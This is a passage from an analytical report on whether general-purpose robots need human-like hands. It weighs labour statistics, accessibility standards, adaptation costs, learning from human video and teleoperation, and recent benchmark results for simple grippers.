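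The bureau's definition of fine manipulation is also much broader than Sanctuary AI's use of it suggests. It covers picking, pinching, touching or otherwise working mainly with the fingers instead of the whole hand or arm. That includes a dental hygienist scraping tartar off teeth, but also a bartender tapping an order into a touch screen, which takes only one contact moving in one direction. A gripper can pinch and pick too, so a definition based on how people usually use their hands doesn't establish what a robot would need.

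The definition of fine manipulation has become even broader since Sanctuary AI used it. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics included keyboard use, and the share of workers needing fine manipulation rose above 99.5%. The bureau warns against comparing years, and the new definition alone could explain the rise. The bureau found that 66.3% of workers needed fine manipulation to use a keyboard, a task that software can do without a hand.

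The statistic may leave out the best examples for Sanctuary AI's argument. The bureau's other category, gross manipulation, covers seizing, holding and turning things, including using the fingers as an extension of the hand to hold or operate a tool. A welder cutting metal with tin snips falls under gross manipulation, so a fitter squeezing a drill's trigger probably does too. Gross manipulation is just as common, with more than 99.5% of workers needing it in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026). Because nearly every worker needs both kinds, we can't tell from either percentage which jobs need a more capable hand.

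The survey records whether a job takes one hand or two. In 2024, fine manipulation took both hands for 57.9% of chefs and head cooks and 26.7% of heavy truck drivers. This is some evidence for giving a robot a second arm. The survey doesn't measure how many fingers a task takes or how many must move independently. The figures on fingertip grips that Montagnani and colleagues cite come closer to measuring this, but they still describe what people did with five fingers available.

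### Buildings that work with a closed fist

Many handles and switches have to suit people who can't use their fingers well. In the United States, the standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act cover "operable parts" such as door handles, light switches, taps, window latches and the controls on appliances and cash machines. According to the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*, people must be able to work these parts with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting the wrist, and with no more than 5 pounds of force (22.2 newtons).

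Lever handles, U-shaped pulls and flip switches meet the accessibility standards, as do push buttons that need no more than the permitted force. Round door knobs don't, because people have to grip them with the whole hand and twist. The U.S. Access Board calls operating a part with a closed fist a good test, though the standards don't require it.

A robot's shut gripper is roughly equivalent to a closed fist. The force limit is also well within a gripper's power. Two pads squeezing with 45 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.5 can pull with 45 newtons before they slip, about twice the force a compliant handle may require. Covered parts must also be within reach of someone in a wheelchair, usually between 15 and 48 inches (38 and 122 cm) from the floor, so a robot doesn't need a person's height to reach them.

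Nobody wrote these rules for robots, but they weaken the argument that a robot must be human-like to work in a building full of human fittings. Building owners have already paid for much of the adaptation that a simple robot would need, and the changes will stay because people need them.

The rules help a robot get around a building more than they help it work there, because they cover fixed parts and leave out most things that people pick up. Locks and the handles of fire-extinguisher cabinets have to comply, but keys and the extinguishers themselves don't. Nor do the standards cover tools, bottles, clothes or packaging. Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide* also gives an exemption for parts that only service or maintenance staff will use, so a repair robot could get through every door easily and still have to turn a valve that needs a hard grip. Most private houses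 are outside the standards as well, and many still have round knobs and taps that have to be twisted.

### Changing the tool instead of the hand

Since other devices could in principle operate nearly every object on the list, the argument depends mostly on cost. Replacing a doorknob with a lever is cheap, but replacing everything a robot might touch is not, and Brett Adcock's argument for humanoids relies on that difference. Brooks quotes him as saying that the choice is between "millions of different types of robots" and one humanoid able to do millions of tasks. But there are other options, since one robot arm can use several end effectors through a tool changer, and an owner can alter the few objects that cause trouble.

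A buyer can compare the options with a simple rule. Let H be the extra cost of human-like hands for one robot, A the average cost of adapting one workplace to simpler end effectors, W the number of workplaces each robot serves, and R the number of robots that share each workplace. The hands are cheaper when

H < A × W ÷ R.

Paxton puts the best current hands, such as the Sharpa Wave, at over $50,000 each, so a pair costs around $100,000. Suppose that adapting a factory workstation costs $10,000, and that one robot works there for years. Adapting the workstation then costs about a tenth as much as the hands. Now suppose that a repair robot visits 200 houses a year, and that each would need $600 of new fittings and special parts. Adapting them all would cost $120,000, so the hands would be the cheaper option within a year. These adaptation costs are invented, but with any plausible costs, the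 number of different places a robot works in matters a great deal.

The price of the hand matters just as much. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* also lists the CRAFT hand at about $600 and an advanced version of the LEAP hand at $3,000. If a pair of $600 hands worked well and lasted, even the factory might prefer them to a $10,000 alteration. Paxton expects capable hands to cost a few thousand dollars within five years, but he also names reliability as an unsolved problem, and repairing or replacing a cheap hand every month would be expensive. The rule also treats the two options as equally good at the work, but a workstation built around one task will often be faster than any hand, which gives factories another reason to adapt.

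The repair example also somewhat overstates the case for human-like hands, because a repair robot can bring its own tools. Its drill can have a socket that locks onto the arm and a trigger that the robot's computer controls directly. The owner buys that drill once, however many houses the robot visits. Only the things that stay in the house count towards A for each visit, such as the stiff tap, the childproof bottle, the odd-shaped vacuum cleaner and the shirt on the chair.

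The argument therefore depends on the premise about cost, which is strongest where a robot must handle many objects that its designers can't control or predict. This is true of housework, home care and varied repair work. The premise is also strong in workshops where people and robots share tools, if altering a tool for the robot would make it worse for people. It is much weaker in a warehouse or on a production line, where one owner chooses the packaging, tools and layout, and can spread the cost of a change over years of identical work.

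Even in an unfamiliar home, the saving comes from one device that can use most objects as they are, and that device doesn't need to copy the whole human hand. Three fingers arranged to fit handles made for people may be enough. A maker who adds a fourth and fifth has to weigh their benefit against their price and upkeep.

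## Does learning from human video and teleoperation favour human-like hands?

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable store of robot movements. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that AgiBot World, a large collection that includes recordings from 100 robots, holds 2,976 hours of data. People use their hands all day, and head-mounted cameras can film them. Humanoid makers expect a robot with a human-like hand to learn more from this video than one with a gripper, because the recorded movements need less change to suit the robot. Whether they are right depends on how much is lost in that conversion and whether engineers can avoid the loss.

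### How retargeting works

To turn a person's hand movements into robot commands, retargeting software must first locate the fingers. From video, it estimates the positions of typically 21 points on each hand, one at the wrist and four along each finger. A glove measures finger positions more directly. Pei writes that commercial gloves track 25 joints 120 times a second and keep working when an object hides the fingers from a camera, though nearby metal and motors interfere with them.

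An engineer then chooses which points on the robot should follow which points on the person. A common choice is the arrow from the tip of the thumb to the tip of each other finger, because these arrows describe how the hand closes on an object. The software searches for the robot joint angles that bring the robot's arrows as close as possible to the person's. A typical version minimises

E(q) = Σ wᵢ ‖s hᵢ − rᵢ(q)‖² + λ ‖q − q₀‖²,

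where q is the list of robot joint angles, hᵢ is the person's arrow to finger i, rᵢ(q) is the robot's arrow to the matching finger, s scales for the difference in hand size, and wᵢ sets how much each finger matters. The last term does the smoothing. It penalises large jumps from q₀, the joint angles a moment earlier, and λ sets how strongly.

The software also has to choose angles that the robot's joints can reach, and some versions rule out postures in which fingers collide. If a person is controlling the robot live, the software has to compute a new posture many times a second. Kilohertz-Safe, one method in Pei's survey, takes about 9 milliseconds per solution on a hand with 20 degrees of freedom, and more than 95% of its solutions meet its safety criteria.

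### A jar lid with five, three and two fingers

Suppose a person grips an 8 cm wide jar lid from above. The thumb presses on one side of the rim. The four fingertips are spaced 40° apart around the far side, with the middle and ring fingers on either side of the point opposite the thumb.

A five-fingered robot hand of the same size can match all four arrows if its fingers can spread sideways. If the hand is 20% larger, setting the scale factor s to 1.2 gives a posture that looks right, but the fingertips lie on a circle 9.6 cm across and stay 8 mm clear of the lid all the way round. Setting s to 1 puts them back on the rim in a slightly more closed posture. A larger hand that copies the human posture faithfully can therefore fail to grasp the lid, because the lid is still the same size.

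With three fingers, the result depends on which human fingertips the engineer matches to the robot's. Matching by name uses the thumb, index and middle fingers. The index and middle fingers then both push the lid towards the side where the ring and little fingers used to be, and only friction stops it from sliding away. Matching the thumb, index and little fingers instead puts the three contacts exactly 120° apart, which is about the best three-fingered grip on a lid. The engineer chooses the pairs before the software runs, so solving the formula can't produce this improvement.

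A two-finger gripper can vary only the distance between its pads. If one pad follows the thumb and the other follows all four fingertips equally, the best opening is 6.9 cm. The lid stops the pads at 8 cm and the motor keeps pushing, so the gripper holds on. If the person then turns the lid by 30° with the fingertips alone, the same calculation gives an opening of 6.0 cm, so the gripper squeezes harder but doesn't turn the lid.

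When a person in a demonstration twists a jar lid with their fingers, an engineer can have the robot turn its wrist instead, and this works well. The same substitution does not work when the fingers do different things at once, as when one pulls a trigger while the rest hold the handle, because a gripper cannot reproduce the separate movements.

Some human motion is lost in retargeting even when the robot hand also has five fingers. Pei cites a systematic comparison of retargeting methods, which concluded that none can fully reproduce human motion because the mechanics differ. Pei also divides the embodiment gap into five parts: the shape of the hand, the meaning of each joint command, what the cameras and other sensors record, the strength and stiffness of the joints, and timing. Giving a robot five fingers helps with shape and makes the commands easier to match, but it doesn't fix weak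 motors, delays or a misplaced camera.

### What human video has taught robot hands

In the doctoral thesis *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, Kenneth Shaw (2026), who developed the LEAP hands, argues that robot hands can learn from human videos because they are structured like human hands. The similarity doesn't have to be exact, since the original LEAP hand has four fingers. Some of the information in a video also isn't about fingers. Shaw wants a robot to pick up a knife by the handle and not the blade, and a gripper could learn that from the same video. For harder tasks, Shaw collected better demonstrations by having people in motion-capture gloves operate the robot, which suggests that video alone had not been enough.

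Figure makes the same case commercially. Its *Project Go-Big* calls it a "unique structural advantage" that a humanoid's viewpoint and joints resemble a person's. The company arranged to film in homes owned by the property firm Brookfield. After training on human video alone, its robot could walk through cluttered rooms to a place that someone named. The robot did learn from people, but it learned to walk to a place, which a robot with suction cups instead of hands could also have learned.

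Figure has since built a phone app that pays people to film their own work. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, 44,000 people use the app each week, and users have uploaded more than 16 million videos and been paid $15 million, a little under a dollar per video. The app processes 30 minutes of uploads every second, or about 43,000 hours a day before filtering. Figure plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the next year, but it has published no measurement of how much the videos improve its robots' hands.

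Human video is abundant, but most of it doesn't record where the fingers are. In *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that Ego4D, a well-known collection of first-person video, has no hand tracking of its own and doesn't focus on handling objects. They therefore recorded 829 hours of new video at Apple with a headset that tracks every joint of both hands, covering 194 tabletop tasks from tying shoelaces to folding laundry.

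The best evidence that such data helps a many-jointed hand comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video, including Apple's 829 hours. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and retargeted them to the joints of the five-fingered Sharpa Wave hand. During pretraining, the early, general stage of training, the policy learned to predict how the wrist and those joints would move next.

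The team then trained the policy on a much smaller set of matched recordings, with about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar things, filmed from similar camera positions. Finally, they trained it on up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task. The five tasks were rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The full training sequence raised the average success rate by 54% over a policy with no pretraining.

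To measure the effect of quantity, Zheng and colleagues left out the matched recordings and varied the amount of human video. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting human movements fell along a smooth curve,

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D,

where L is the average squared error and D the quantity of video. They describe D as hours, but the formula only makes sense with D in thousands of hours, since otherwise the error would drop below zero at about 3,000 hours. Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by about 0.002, however much data there already is.

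They also repeated the pretraining without the finger movements, so that the policy learned only how people move their wrists. It did badly on every task, especially with the tongs and the cards, where it often gripped too weakly or closed the hand too soon. Training on fingertip positions gave better but uneven results, because small errors in a fingertip's position led to implausible joint angles. Training on the robot's own joint angles worked most consistently. Finger movements in human video therefore contain information that a many-jointed hand can use and a gripper mostly can't.

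None of this compares a human-like hand with a gripper trained on the same video. The closest result comes from a system called Liber-0. Pei reports in one sentence that a more human-like robot benefited more from the same human data. This directly supports the humanoid makers' case, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the fingers, the arms or the position of the cameras.

### Grippers learn from human video too

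If the data argument were decisive, a robot with a two-finger gripper should learn little from videos of people. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, an American robot software company, tested this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They took a policy that the company had already trained on robot data and trained it further on a mixture of robot recordings and 14 hours of human video. Each of their four tests involved something that appeared only in the human video, such as an unfamiliar home or a new rule.

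| Test | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, the third a score for objects put in the right place, and the fourth the share of eggs sorted correctly. Without the human video, the robot could pick up an egg and put it in a carton but had not learned to sort the eggs by colour.

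Kareer and colleagues avoided most of the retargeting problem by ignoring individual finger movements. They treated the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a single object and recorded only how it moved and turned. They did not estimate from video how far the hand was open, because this is difficult when it is holding something. The policy learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. Scale Labs used a similar representation in its experiments because human recordings have nothing that corresponds to a robot arm's joint angles.

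So the grippers learned where to reach and what to do there, but nothing about using fingers. That is most of what a robot needs to know for tidying and sorting, but it would help far less with separating a card from a deck. Zheng and colleagues' wrist-only test suggests that a hand does badly when it gets only this information.

The benefit also depended heavily on earlier training. Human video didn't help when the policy had trained on no robot data, or on only a quarter of the variety in the company's collection. It helped a lot once the policy had trained on three quarters or more, and most when the training included other types of robot. As training became more varied, the policy's internal representations of human and robot recordings overlapped more, although no one had programmed them to. Kareer and colleagues think that varied training teaches a policy to recognise the same action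 in different bodies. If so, training can compensate for some of the physical differences that a human-like hand would remove.

Human video also worked about as well as an equal amount of data from the robot itself on the egg and dresser tasks. It was clearly worse on the table task, but still helped about as much as recordings from a different model of robot arm.

Human pretraining can also help robot hands that are more complex than a gripper but simpler than a human hand. Zheng and colleagues adapted their policy to a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, whose three-fingered hand has seven degrees of freedom. After further training that included some recordings from this robot, the policy with human pretraining beat the one without it by more than 30 percentage points on both test tasks, putting a pen in a container and moving plates to a rack. Much of what the policy learned was therefore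 useful to a three-fingered hand, even though the original retargeting was for a five-fingered one. Both tasks consist mainly of picking up and placing objects, so they don't show whether finer finger movements would also transfer.

### Making the person use the robot's hand

Another way to deal with the embodiment gap is to have people use a robot-style gripper while recording. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) is a handheld parallel-jaw gripper that tracks its own movement while a person uses it to fold a towel or load a dishwasher. A robot with the same type of gripper can follow the recording without converting finger movements into gripper movements. The recording also contains only movements the gripper can make, since the person had to do the job with two jaws.

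This method already produces very large amounts of data. The start-up Generalist AI collects recordings with wearable pincers that it calls "data hands" (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). *GEN-1* reports that the company has collected half a million hours, about 24 times the video in *EgoScale*. Its next model can attempt a new short task after a single recording from a pair of handheld grippers, with 59% success across ten tasks (*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*). In some cases it can also copy a person who shows it the task with bare hands.

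The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi pretrained a policy on more than 100,000 hours of UMI recordings. With under ten hours of further training per task, the policy succeeded 75% of the time on tasks such as packing a phone and feeding paper into a printer, compared with 40% for a model from Physical Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*.

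These collections weaken the claim that only a human-like robot can draw on large amounts of human experience. However, Kareer and colleagues note that handheld devices make it hard for the operator to work naturally. Bare-hand video avoids this problem. A cook or an electrician might wear a camera for a whole shift but would be unlikely to work that long with a handheld gripper. The data will also lack any task that needs more than two jaws. That doesn't matter for a robot with the same gripper, but it limits what the data can be used for later.

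Makers can apply the same idea to hands with more fingers by having people wear a glove or frame that moves only as the robot's hand can. The home-robot company Sunday Robotics does this with its Skill Capture Glove, which matches its robot's non-human hand. Pei mentions a company that reports about ten million glove recordings from homes. For the research system MILE, engineers designed the wearable frame and the robot hand together, so that each joint on one matches a joint on the other to within a degree.

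Such equipment can be cheap. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* puts the parts for AirExo-2, a wearable arm frame, at about $600, compared with $40,000 to $60,000 for a teleoperation station with two sets of arms. The main drawback is that each glove suits only one design of robot hand. If the maker changes the hand, it usually has to retarget the old recordings or make new ones. Video of bare hands doesn't go out of date in this way, and a company that expects to redesign its robot every year may value that more than an exact match with its current hand.

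Pei's account of Liber-0 suggests how much a close match helps. With the same later training, 10,000 hours of glove data did better than 2 million hours of web video. Much of that difference probably comes from accurate tracking and suitable activities, since web video often shows hands poorly or not at all. But a 200-fold difference in quantity is too large to ignore. A maker can also get good glove data for a three-fingered hand as easily as for a five-fingered one.

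### Operating the robot directly

Teleoperation has so far favoured devices simpler than a human-like hand. It is sometimes grouped with video as a reason to copy the human hand, because the operator's fingers can drive the robot's fingers one for one. But an operator can fully control a parallel-jaw gripper with one trigger, while Pei describes operating a hand with 20 joints as slow. Most systems also give the operator no sense of force.

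Camera-based tracking is the cheapest way to control a many-fingered hand, but it becomes unsteady when one finger hides another. In a user study of DexDirect, a control system, people using a camera-based alternative never succeeded at wiping a whiteboard or typing. Participants collected 17 times as many successful demonstrations with DexDirect as with AnyTeleop, one of the retargeting methods that did poorly in Sadjadpour and colleagues' simulations.

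Better software is reducing this handicap. ResPilot, another system in Pei's survey, asks each operator to copy 24 hand postures, which takes about four and a half minutes, and uses them to correct its retargeting. The robot's fingertips can then reach far enough for finger gaiting. With DexterityGen, the operator only indicates roughly what the hand should do, and a controller trained in advance produces the finger movements. Because the operator's own finger movements then matter less, there is also less reason for the robot's fingers to resemble human ones.

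Teleoperation also can't grow as fast as video, whatever the hand, because each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time. But human recordings don't fully replace robot data. Pei reports that in DexWild, part of Shaw's thesis, a five-to-one mixture of human to robot data did worse than a two-to-one mixture. The right proportion probably depends on how well the human and robot match, but even Zheng and colleagues needed a few hours of robot data to get the best from 20,000 hours of human recordings.

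### One policy for many hands

The data argument depends on each robot design needing its own training data. If a policy trained on one hand could work on another, recordings from any hand would help train all of them, and resembling the human hand would matter less.

*DexGrasp-Zero* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single grasping policy in simulation on four hands of different shapes and sizes. It represents each hand as a network of parts, such as fingertips, finger segments and the wrist, connected as they are on the real hand. For each part, the policy can specify a bend towards the palm, a sideways spread or a twist. A fixed table for each hand converts these movements into joint commands and drops any the hand can't perform. The policy also receives the length and limits of each part, so it can adjust for short fingers or stiff joints.

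This differs from the usual approach, in which a policy chooses a target such as a fingertip position and separate software retargets it to each hand. Wu and colleagues object that the hand may not be able to reach the target. Their own policy picked up objects in 85% of simulated attempts with two hands it had never trained on. With three real hands and ten unfamiliar objects, it averaged 82%, ranging from 72% on one five-fingered hand to 88% on the four-fingered LEAP hand.

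Human video can be converted in a similar way. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, describes Ego2Robot, a project that has turned first-person video into 18,561 hours of training data for 15 different robot bodies. One recording of a person can therefore serve many designs, though converting it for a hand with fewer fingers still loses whatever the person's other fingers did.

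So far these results are mostly about grasping. Wu and colleagues' policy only has to pick things up, and all the hands it uses have at least four fingers and a recognisable thumb. People most want dexterous hands for skills that depend on continuous contact, such as turning a screw or sliding a card, but Pei finds little evidence that these skills transfer between differently shaped hands without further training.

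### The force that the recordings leave out

Video records finger positions and retargeting reproduces them, but neither captures force, and a human-like hand shape can't fix that. A person resting a fingertip on a tomato can hold their fingers in almost the same position as a person pressing hard on a jar lid.

Many robot joints behave like springs, pushing in proportion to the distance between where they are and where the controller has told them to go. If a fingertip pushes with 1 newton for each millimetre of that distance, it needs a target 10 mm inside a lid to press on it with 10 newtons. But the video shows the person's fingertip on the surface, so a robot that copies it perfectly sets its target there and presses with no force. The two-finger gripper on the jar lid, by contrast, squeezed hard because of a mismatch in the geometry, and would have squeezed a ripe tomato of that size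 just as hard.

Policies can partly overcome this by learning from the robot's own recordings, which include the commands that produced a firm hold. This may be one reason a small amount of robot data helps so much. It doesn't help much with tasks that need a particular force at each moment, and Pei points out that teleoperators don't touch the objects either, so their demonstrations don't show how people normally use contact. Brooks objects to learning dexterity from video because the same information is missing.

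Researchers are trying several ways to supply the missing touch data. *Ego2Contact* (2026) sets out to predict touch from first-person video. Adding touch-sensitive fingertips to MILE raised its success rate by 25% on average. In KineDex, a person guides the robot's fingers by hand while sensors on the fingers record contact. This method was more than twice as fast as teleoperation on two tasks, and the resulting policies succeeded in 74.4% of attempts at tasks that depend on contact.

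A matched device has an advantage over bare-hand video for measuring force, because its maker can put the same sensor in the tool that the person holds and the one on the robot, so the two readings are comparable. Forces are hardest to get from bare-hand video, the most human-like source of data, because a similar sensor on the hand would cover the skin that people feel with.

### Whether more data widens the gap

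In the largest experiment with human video so far, another American company, Dyna Robotics (2026), pretrained a model called DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of it, without any robot recordings. The model then needed 13 minutes of further data (about ten, by topicqueue's reading of the technical report) to make a pair of five-fingered hands twist open a bottle cap. On 14 tasks, with some robot training added, the average score was 20% after 1,000 hours of human video, 28% after 10,000, 45% after 100,000 and 53% after a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million.

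The curve for predicting human movement is much flatter. According to gmagazine, the error is proportional to D^−0.018, where D is the amount of data, so a thousand times as much data reduces it by only about 12%. Small improvements in prediction evidently accompany large improvements in task performance. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, also reports no levelling off, over a range that topicqueue puts at roughly 5,300 to 53,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that human video can outperform real-robot data for pretraining.

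These results make human video more valuable, but they don't show which hand gains most from it. According to topicqueue, Dyna took its movement labels from wrist position and grasp signals, which a gripper can follow nearly as well as a hand. None of these studies compared a gripper and a human-like hand on the same tasks after training both on growing amounts of the same video.

The shape of the curves still gives some guidance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a human-like hand needed only a third as much video as a less human-like one to reach the same level. If the completion scores in *EgoScale* rise by the same amount with each doubling of the data, tripling the data is worth about 0.15 points whether the maker starts with 1,000 hours or 5,000. The human-like hand's advantage in performance would stay the same as the collections grew, then disappear as both hands approached a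 perfect score. The maker of the less human-like hand could also make up the difference by collecting more video. To match a human-like hand trained on 10,000 hours, it would need 20,000 more, which is less than Figure's app takes in each day. To match one trained on a million hours, it would need 2 million more, or nearly seven weeks of uploads.

Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that the data advantage of human-like hands shrinks with better training, since grippers gained more from human video as the policies improved. Liber-0 points the other way. Most likely, both are right about different tasks. Reaching, carrying, sorting and tidying depend mostly on the wrist, so large and varied training should make the shape of the hand less and less important. For tasks with tongs, cards and triggers, more video increases what a many-jointed hand can learn, but a gripper's single joint still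 limits it. The data advantage could grow for these tasks, although three or four well-placed fingers might be enough to get most of it.

A company starting today with no data of its own therefore has a fair reason to prefer a human-like hand, especially if it can film thousands of people at work for about a dollar a clip. But this doesn't show that the hand is necessary, because Generalist AI and Xiaomi have shown that a company can also give people a gripper to use and collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data that match it exactly.

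## How much can simple grippers and tool changers do?

Mason, Srinivasa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University suspected that robots could do much more with simple hands than they were doing. *Generality and Simple Hands* (2010) defines a simple hand as one with few motors, a few simple sensors and no complicated mechanism, so that it stays small, light and cheap. They grant that complex hands should be able to do more, because extra joints let a hand fit itself to more object shapes and because limiting the number of parts rules out most possible hands.

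But they also point out that people do a great deal with a prosthetic hook or remote-controlled pincers, and that no robot of the time could do as much on its own with any hand. So the hand was not the main thing limiting robots. They could have improved without better hands, though this argument doesn't establish by how much.

### A hand that works out what it has caught

Mason and colleagues modeled their gripper on a pickup tool sold in hardware shops, which has four spring-steel fingers and a single control. Their prototype had three thin steel fingers around a flat palm 10 cm across. One motor closed all three fingers through springs, and a sensor at the base of each finger measured its angle. The robot had to take exactly one marker from a bin full of whiteboard markers and determine which way it was pointing.

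Robots usually do this by finding a marker with a camera, choosing where to touch it and placing the fingers there. This one pushed its hand into the bin blind, twisting from side to side to get through the pile, and closed its fingers until the motor stalled. It shook the hand on the way out so whatever it had grabbed could settle. The software worked out what the hand was holding only afterwards, from the three finger angles.

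The software had learned this from earlier grasps, for which people had recorded how many markers the hand held and, if it held only one, which way that marker pointed. It worked because the hand was slippery, so a marker would slide until it reached one of a few stable positions, each of which left the fingers at recognisable angles. A hand with more friction would hold a marker wherever it first touched it, which would make the angles less informative.

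In 200 attempts, the hand came out with one marker 83 times, with none 57 times, and with two or three 60 times. The software distinguished a single marker from the other outcomes with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for always answering "not one". Its estimate of a marker's direction was off by 13° on average, compared with 45° for random guessing. Discarding the grasps with uncertain estimates reduced the error to about 8°.

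A robot that recognises its failures can drop the markers and try again, so at a success rate of 41.5% it would need about two and a half attempts per marker. Learning and repetition thus partly made up for the hand's lack of precision. The evidence for generality is weak, though, because the measured trials used only one kind of object. The hand couldn't move a marker within its grasp, and nobody had yet programmed the robot to put one down carefully.

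Two competitions in 2015 tested simple hands on more varied work. A team from the Technical University of Berlin used a suction cup attached to a vacuum cleaner to win the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in which robots took assorted products from warehouse shelves. In the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, robots had to open a door, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall with a power tool. Several teams used three-fingered hands from Robotiq. Human operators guided those robots, so the contest is better evidence of what the hands can do than of what robots can do on their own.

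Suction still suits warehouse picking. ARLOG has built a picking robot with a suction gripper for businesses that run only one shift and couldn't easily justify a more expensive machine, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Danish startup ARLOG develops AI picking robots for AutoStore warehouses* (2026).

### Two-finger robots by late 2026

Physical Intelligence has published some of the most detailed results for robots with parallel-jaw grippers. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy that controls several kinds of robot, all with these grippers. Robots running this policy make espresso, fold laundry, build cardboard boxes, peel vegetables and change the bag in a rubbish bin.

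Engineers often train policies only on good demonstrations, because a policy that copies a mixture of good and bad attempts tends to do something in between. π0.7 also learned from failures and clumsy attempts, but each recording was labelled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, its operators request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, adding poorer recordings kept improving the policy when they were labelled, but could make it worse when they weren't. A second model can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which gives the policy a specific goal.

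π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on. It matched the company's separate policies specialised for individual tasks, and was faster than they were at varied laundry and box building. Those speeds are relative to older policies, so they don't show how close the robot is to a person's pace. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, success fell to between 60% and 80%.

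One of these tests helps separate the limits of the robot's hardware from those of its software. The policy had learned to fold T-shirts with small, light arms, and the team then ran it on two much heavier industrial arms, where it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who controlled the heavy arms directly succeeded 80.6% of the time, and they had never folded a shirt with those arms either. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), describes the arms as hard to operate and their grippers as relatively imprecise. Some of the failures may therefore come from the hardware, although the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

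In another test, the problem was clearly the instructions rather than the gripper. The robot had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. An early version succeeded 5% of the time. A researcher named Shi says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup* that the team spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, and the rate rose to 95%. The task wasn't wholly new, since the company later found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its training data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't always tell which tasks are new.

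Physical Intelligence also tested the policy in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying and wiping up spills. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than the company's earlier policies did. The sequences were fairly short, and the new appliance tasks took up to five minutes. The policy builds on a memory system that the company developed for tasks longer than ten minutes.

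Robots with more human-like hands have not clearly done better in unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. Making a bed is harder than most of the tasks in Physical Intelligence's tests, so comparing the two companies' percentages doesn't show which type of hand is better. A version of Figure's model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9% of trials, so here too the training made a very large difference.

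Some of this work has moved into ordinary businesses. *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dyna's robots were folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day before they began to spread through the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung in August 2026. One robot doing all of that in a ten-hour day would finish a napkin about every 22 seconds. Napkins, like towels, are a favourable case for a simple device.

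Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wider range of commercial uses. One customer's robot smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly, using a policy the customer developed in four days. Another customer uses the company's models to drive a wheel loader, whose end effector is a bucket. Few of these examples include success rates. A company that packs orders with the models told Physical Intelligence that each generation made fewer errors, but it still employs remote staff to step in when a robot gets stuck.

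### Holson's household contest

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of fifteen challenges by Benjie Holson, is a good test of grippers because Holson meant many of the tasks to be too hard for them. It has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. The robot must work by itself, in a single uncut video at normal speed, but it may have wheels instead of legs and take up to ten times as long as Holson took. A medal requires only one success, so it shows that a device can do the task but not how reliably. Even so, one success without a human-like hand is enough to refute the claim that the task strictly requires one.

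Physical Intelligence entered three months later with an earlier model, two-finger grippers and no force sensors. It collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. The company claimed the gold task in three events and the silver in the other two.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* gives a total of 11 of the 15 tasks. That seems to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool, against the rules. Different entrants completed two of the other tasks. IHMC Robotics got a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled up matching socks.

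Holson had given reasons for expecting most of the tasks to be hard for existing robot hands. The table compares some of those reasons with what happened when Physical Intelligence tried the tasks.

| Task | What Holson thought it would take | Result with grippers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a window with a spray bottle | A strong finger that moves separately | Done |
| Make a peanut butter sandwich | A firm hold on the knife, after adjusting the grip | Done |
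| Use a dog-waste bag | Fingertips that slide to separate the opening | Done |
| Turn a sock inside out | Reaching inside and pinching the cloth | Done, after about eight hours of demonstrations |
| Unlock a door with a key | Turning the key within the hand | Done, but not with one hand alone |
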